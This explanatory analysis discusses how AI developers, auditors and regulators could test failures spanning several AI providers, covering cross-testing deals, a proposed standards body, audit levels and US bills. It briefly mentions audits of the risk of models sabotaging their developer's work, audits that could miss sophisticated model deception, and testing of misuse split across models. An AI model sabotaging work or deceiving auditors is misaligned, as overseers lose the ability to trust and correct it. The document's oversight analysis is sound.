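OpenAI could have counted these joint failures with little extra work wherever it gave every model the same prompts. Anthropic's conversations would be harder to compare because the Claude agent responded to what each model wrote, so no two conversations were the same.

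Neither company could have learned about shared outages this way, because API access does not reveal which building a model runs in or how many extra customers its provider could serve.

### Did they sign an agreement in 2026?

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to a formal arrangement in 2026. Earlier that year, they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* reports that each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

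News reports disagree about what happened next. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a claim that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Information did not know whether they had finalised it, and neither company would comment. Most likely, the talks stalled before the summer and some outlets mistook old negotiations for new ones.

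The promise not to keep data would have addressed an earlier dispute. Soon after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes, iAfrica reported. A tester could also train a cheaper imitation of a rival's model on that model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

However, the same promise could make cross-provider tests harder. If "data" includes a model's answers, OpenAI could not keep Claude's answers and compare them with those of next year's GPT. It also could not save a conversation between two agents in case an investigator needed it later. The companies could avoid this problem by giving the records to a third party that doesn't train models.

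Liability may be an even bigger obstacle. Elon Musk has argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing may be unstable, because the first companies to take part create a written record that could be used against them, while the others avoid creating one. But that record is also one of the few things that could make a company act on a rival's warning. OpenAI can't order Anthropic to fix a fault, but Anthropic's lawyers might take a written warning seriously.

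Musk proposed a much larger scheme in September. He wants SpaceX's AI business, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to test one another's models, according to Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. If nine companies each tested the other eight, they would run 72 sets of tests, and they would need 36 agreements if every pair signed its own. The companies would still be testing each model separately, unless some of them agreed to connect their agents.

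### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A central body would need only nine agreements, one with each company. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release.

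Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's September statement described a plan, and none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since.

The authority would have four main tasks, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*:

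1. support tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
2. write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
4. accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would also run tests. Some members wanted the authority to supplement CAISI, the US government's testing centre, because they doubted that CAISI had enough resources. They had not settled how the two would divide the work.

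All four tasks could help with cross-provider failures if the companies designed them to. For example, incident rules could require a common identifier for messages between agents, and auditors could ask every company the same questions about its data centres. Neither idea appears in the reported plans.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. Membership rules were still undecided in September. SpaceX, which owned the Memphis site behind Grok's outage on 3 September, is not one of the three founders. If it did not join, the authority could ask Anthropic about its use of Memphis but would have no power over SpaceX.

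### Why the financial model may not transfer

The founders modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. FINRA works partly because most firms that trade securities for the public must join by law. It can fine or expel members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

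The AI authority would have none of this support at first. The companies plan to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and its enforcement powers are unclear. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, but an AI company that left the new authority could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers required membership.

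The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. OpenAI later cited that accord when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will study OpenAI's own models and safeguards, and none is a rival developer.

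### Do they need an exemption from competition law?

Competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves, even when their intentions are good. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He pointed to airlines, which have long helped one another with safety.

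Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would explicitly let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. A person familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that it had become part of an annual defence bill by mid-September.

Lehane is probably right about exchanges of test results. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that Claude is too easily persuaded to help with fraud, customers get a safer product and the companies still compete. An agreement to slow development would be harder to defend, because rivals would be jointly limiting what they sell. The September talks seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

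Displaced load falls between these two cases. Companies could use figures on one another's spare capacity to plan for an outage, but also to decide when to raise prices. The exemption Banks and Schiff proposed would not clearly cover this information, since an ordinary outage is neither an attack nor a loss of control. It would not clearly cover shared factual mistakes either. The companies could reduce the legal risk by giving their figures to a neutral body that reported only whether the combined capacity was enough.

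### Who would write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies choosing them. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies had already lobbied there for rivals such as Meta and SpaceX's AI business to face the same government requirements.

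The companies argue that the work needs money and expertise found mostly in the industry. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funds, mainly from AI companies, to hire the best specialists and pay for computing power. The founders can also fairly say that they sought government oversight first. A test of several providers is more useful when none can opt out, so the founders' lobbying does not prove bad faith.

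Even so, Gomez has a good point about costs. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 5% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The founders might in good faith consider such an audit reasonable and still drive out smaller competitors. If that left customers with fewer providers, more of them would depend on the same models. Smaller developers and deployers should therefore help write the rules, and fees should depend on a company's size.

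The founders could also avoid setting rules that would embarrass all of them. None would gain much from publishing a list of the data centres it shares with competitors, although customers choosing a backup would find it very useful.

### What developers can do without waiting

Developers can repair their own systems, which no other tester can do directly. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic connected a buying agent to a selling agent and found that the two agents interpreted "deadline" differently. Engineers from both companies could check their own logs, agree on one meaning and run the test again that afternoon. They could also test unreleased agents, which the European Commission may have no power to demand.

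Testing one another depends on both companies wanting to cooperate. If Anthropic decided that its agent was already correct, OpenAI could change its own agent or stop the test, but could not make Anthropic do anything. Each would also have a reason to blame the other and to keep quiet about a fault that made both look bad. They could reduce this temptation by agreeing beforehand to publish the results, whatever they were.

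Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety tests, because such exercises take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials could reach more people. Anthropic has released some of its own, so a tester with no stake in either company can now run the same tests on both companies' models and count the failures the models share.

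## What can independent outside testers do, and what do they lack?

An independent outside tester is an evaluator or auditor that is not a provider, a deployer or a state body. Examples include METR and Apollo Research, two small non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, and security companies that sell assessments. These testers don't compete with the AI companies, and they can find many correlated errors and some interaction failures by putting the same questions to every company's model. But to find shared dependencies or predict displaced load, they need private records from several companies and permission to combine them, which they rarely have.

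### What each degree of access can reveal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary customers. That access was enough for the researchers who compared dozens of models' mistakes. It is also enough to connect agents sold by two companies and test whether they can complete an order together.

Developers give a few testers a private interface, which may include unreleased models, a way to switch off safety filters, or the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities can reveal a mistake that two models both nearly made. Suppose both models choose the correct answer, B, but each gives B a probability of 52% and the same wrong answer, C, 47%. A customer who asked each model once would probably see two correct answers, but the tester would see that a small change in the question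 could make both models wrong.

With access to model internals and training records, the tester could investigate why the models share this weakness. The records might show, for example, that both companies trained their models on the same faulty textbook.

The deepest access resembles an employee's. The list in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes board minutes, internal messages, staff interviews, meetings and casual conversations with employees. A tester could sit in on a meeting about computing capacity and learn how much the company keeps spare.

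| Access | Shared dependency | Displaced load | Correlated error | Interaction failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Hints, such as outages that start together | Hints, such as slow responses after a rival fails | Yes | Yes, for agents on sale |
| Private interface | Little more | Little more | Near misses too | Unreleased agents too |
| Model internals and training records | Little more | Little more | Possible causes | Possible causes |
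| Company records, staff and meetings | One company's sites and suppliers | One company's spare capacity | Problems the company already knows about | Problems the company already knows about |

A tester would learn far more about outages from a list of data centres than from model weights, which companies guard more closely than almost anything else. The list would also be much less dangerous if it leaked.

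### Auditing a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes outside audits of companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use confidential information to check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal.

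The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the company's models, software and computing hardware, and how its managers make safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing one model can give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor might approve the main chatbot while employees use a riskier model that nobody has checked. The company might also give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit, which would make the result out of date. A model that behaves safely in conversation may become dangerous once it can take a long series of actions with tools.

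The paper defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Private interface and some internal information | Differences between written policy and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Several months or more | Some model internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
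| 3 | Several years | Full model access and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 practical and expected levels 3 and 4 to take until at least 2027, even with heavy investment.

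One of the first level 1 audits, in their view, was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A tester could use the same approach for shared dependencies, confirming that two providers' main sites were separate without publishing any addresses.

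The proposed audits would not normally cover that question, because they concentrate on harm that auditors can link directly to one company's action or inaction. Brundage and colleagues leave out *structural* risks, which arise from the way AI changes the world around it, though they don't oppose auditing them. Their examples include society's greater vulnerability to power cuts as it comes to depend on AI. They also leave out companies that only use or integrate other developers' models, which would exclude many gateway companies.

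To check their list of risks, they reviewed the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. They found that the list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI or caused little harm. But the database doesn't record how many providers each incident involved, so this is weak evidence that the list covers cross-provider failures.

Their argument against auditing one model at a time also applies to auditing one company at a time. Providers A and B could both pass at level 4 and still depend on the same cooling system. Level 4 calls for several audit teams with no shared dependencies, presumably so that one fault can't mislead them all, but it doesn't require the same of the companies they audit.

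### What developers want from outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a narrower role for outsiders in its report on third-party assessments. It lists three functions.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's work. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of hacking skill, an assessor might repeat the test, examine whether it measures hacking or only puzzle-solving, or check whether the results support the developer's conclusion.

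*Robustness* means testing the same safety claim in a different way. The assessor chooses its own methods, or tries to break through the model's safeguards as an attacker would.

*Supplementation* means adding skills or staff that the developer lacks. A biologist might help design a test of whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

All three start from one developer's model and its safety claims. Robustness would be the easiest to extend, because an assessor who can choose the method could connect the model to a competitor's agent. Confirmation could also help if an assessor repeated two companies' tests with identical questions and counted the mistakes their models shared.

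The Forum also says that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. This is sensible for protecting secrets, but what assessors need depends on what they are studying. An assessor studying biological weapons doesn't need to know where a model runs, so a company could reasonably withhold that information, even though it would reveal a shared data centre.

The Forum wants assessments that allow comparisons between providers, and rules for sharing findings without exposing trade secrets. It lists both as work still to do.

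### Why a tester may be unable to combine what it knows

Suppose a testing firm works for two AI providers, A and B, under separate confidentiality agreements. A's engineers mention that 60% of A's computers are in one building in Ohio. Later, B gives the firm a list of sites that includes the same address. The firm now knows that a customer who keeps B as a backup for A could lose both.

If each contract lets the firm use a company's information only to assess that company, the firm can't put this finding in either report or warn the customer. A careful firm might not even notice the match, because it would assign different employees to the two clients and keep their files separate.

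Companies and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately, one company at a time, and seldom reveal what they agreed about access or publication, according to Brundage and colleagues, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025, has proposed a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard lets evaluators choose their methods, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, and bars payment that depends on the result. Those terms would protect a tester from pressure by a company, but none of them would let the tester combine information from two companies.

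The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would let a developer stop its yearly auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the building. An auditor who accepted such terms at both A and B would have to compare their data centres from memory.

Brundage and colleagues value auditors who work for several companies because they can notice patterns and spread good practice. But they warn that companies may worry about a shared auditor passing information between them. Access to several providers helps a tester find failures that span their services, but it also makes the tester a risk to its clients.

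Providers' terms of service forbid many kinds of misuse, so honest researchers who use only public interfaces may fear that a safety test will get their accounts suspended or lead to a lawsuit. Jones and colleagues studied a kind of misuse in which someone divides a harmful task among several models. To find out whether providers would notice this, a tester has to behave like the misuser. Asking permission could spoil the test if a provider then watched the tester's accounts more closely. If any one provider suspends the tester, the whole test may have to stop.

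### How a tester could combine its findings

The simplest remedy is for A and B to hire the same tester under one contract to answer one question. The contract could say that the tester may use both companies' information, that both will receive the result, and that neither can block it. It should also specify who else will be told about a serious problem. For example, if more than a quarter of each company's work runs at a shared site, the tester might give them 60 days to respond and then tell customers that the two services are not independent.

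Companies that are reluctant to show each other their records could use a protected data room. In mergers, companies already let a small *clean team* examine both sides' secrets in a closed environment while keeping those secrets from the managers who set prices. To look for shared dependencies, a clean team could work as follows:

1. Each provider supplies its data centre addresses, network suppliers and the share of its service that depends on each.
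2. The team checks the lists against public documents and a sample of internal records.
3. It looks for sites and suppliers that appear on more than one list.
4. Each provider learns only which of its own sites or suppliers another provider also depends on.

The second step matters because a provider could leave out an embarrassing site. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, would give the team a reason to question an Anthropic list that omitted Memphis.

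With only two providers, the last step would reveal each one's location to the other, but with six, a provider would not know which of the other five shared its building. The same team could also estimate displaced load by comparing switching plans with spare capacity.

Some of this comparison could eventually happen inside secure hardware that hides each side's data from the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this kind of evaluation, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

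A tester would also need to repeat the comparison. If A and B each made an important change about once a month, at random times, a result about A alone would stay current for a month on average, but a result about the combination would stay current for only about 15 days. Software that monitors public interfaces for signs that a model has changed could alert testers when to repeat a test of correlated errors, but it would not detect a move to a different data centre.

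Researchers who use public interfaces need legal protection more than a data room. Brundage and colleagues recommend a *safe harbour* that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this themselves without a new law. A test involving several providers would need the same promise from all of them, so standard wording that they could all adopt would help.

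*Tiered disclosure* could determine who sees which results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI risks generally. If several providers shared a data centre, for example, a regulator could receive the address, large deployers could learn which providers are poor backups for each other, and the public could learn only that a problem exists.

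### Four routes to authority

Outside testers have no legal power of their own, so they depend on companies' consent unless a law or agreement supports them. Two proposed US laws and two voluntary agreements could strengthen their position:

| Route | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Does it require cross-provider tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list if the developer is very large | The developer may pay for the yearly audit; the Commerce Department would write funding rules for licensed testers | No |
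| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably the developer, from evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer may pay | None reported |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company, presumably, since it hires the auditor | No |
| Paris call | No public detail | No public detail | None reported, though it mentions cascading risks |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give testers the most power. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

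A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer followed its own safety plan. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed *independent verification organisation*. This verifier would judge whether the plan was good enough and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

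The bill covers only certain catastrophes, such as an AI cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. An ordinary outage across several providers would not count, however much it cost customers.

A dangerous combination of agents might count, because the definition includes a model that contributes materially to such a catastrophe. But A's verifier would have a right to examine only A's systems, not B's. It could report that A's agent might be dangerous alongside another company's, but it might be unable to test the two together.

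The government could connect the findings more easily. It would receive reports on all the very large developers and could ask for the unredacted evidence behind those reports. It could also order extra assessments, so an official who saw the same weakness at A and B could have both companies examined at once. The reports might not mention data centres or spare capacity, though, unless these affected a catastrophic risk.

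#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess developers and their models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but the department would then have to ask a federal judge to stop the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

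Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. That could affect Illinois, whose legislature has passed a bill requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. One federal system could make audits easier to compare than separate state systems, but it would also remove a state's chance to require cross-provider tests before Congress does.

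#### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of 29 September will probably produce results sooner. The Standard reported that the six companies agreed, at a later meeting with officials, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. The December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, and even a level 1 audit typically takes weeks.

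According to Kumari in *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method. It mainly covers dangerous capabilities, alignment and models that break into other systems, so an auditor could meet all its requirements without asking about outages.

Even so, the list of companies is unusually useful for studying the outages of 3 September because it includes SpaceX, its tenants Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI. Six separate auditors could each see only part of the problem, while a single auditor, or six who were allowed to compare answers to the same few questions, could see how the parts fit together. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they could add those questions without a new law.

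#### The Paris call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit reported that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when necessary "to prevent cascading systemic risks". That comes closer to addressing cross-provider failures than anything in the accord. But Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

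All four routes also need better test methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that outside audits under another proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not yet exist. The problem is probably worse for combinations of agents, because nobody has agreed which pairs to test or how many shared mistakes are too many.

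### Can a tester be independent of the companies that pay it?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that won't cause trouble. Both US bills would stop developers from making payment depend on the result, but an auditor might still soften its report in the hope of being hired again. Non-profits that take no fees face similar pressure, because they need developers to keep giving them access.

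Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that people who move between developers and auditors wait before working on a related audit. They also propose that auditing firms disclose their financial ties and avoid depending too much on one client. In other industries, the warning level for fees from one client is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. A firm whose only clients were the six companies in the accord would get about 17% of its fees from each if they paid equally, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

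Such a limit would encourage firms to work for several providers, which would also improve their coverage, but it would not make them independent of the industry. An auditor whose clients were all AI companies might hesitate to publish a list of shared data centres that embarrassed them all. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by requiring licensed verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, although the largest AI companies would be hiring them. A government watchdog would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent in practice.

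Outside testers who also advise developers face another conflict of interest. A firm that helps a developer design a safety test (part of what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation) shouldn't later confirm that the test is sound. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the problem, because the verifier recommends repairs and then judges whether the developer's plan to make them is adequate.

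The verifier would have a strong reason to be careful, since it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This might persuade small firms to examine the most dangerous models, but it would make the threat of losing the licence even more important.

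Testers who work inside a company may learn the most but find it hardest to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues point to Boeing, whose own employees certified much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An outside tester based at an AI company would have a different employer, but might still come to depend on the goodwill of the company's staff.

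Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord had a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues want a body that can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, like the one that already does this for auditors of US public companies. For cross-provider failures, such a body could also require every auditor to ask the same questions about shared suppliers.

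Someone other than the tested company could also pay for testing. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, funds run by regulators and an industry levy, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. A 0.01% levy on a company's $10 billion in revenue would raise $1 million, roughly the minimum cost of a level 2 audit.

Insurers and large deployers seem especially well suited to commission tests across providers, because they lose money when two providers fail together and have little reason to protect either one's reputation. An insurer could already pay a tester to compare the models' mistakes through public interfaces, but it would need both providers to open their records to find out whether they share a building.
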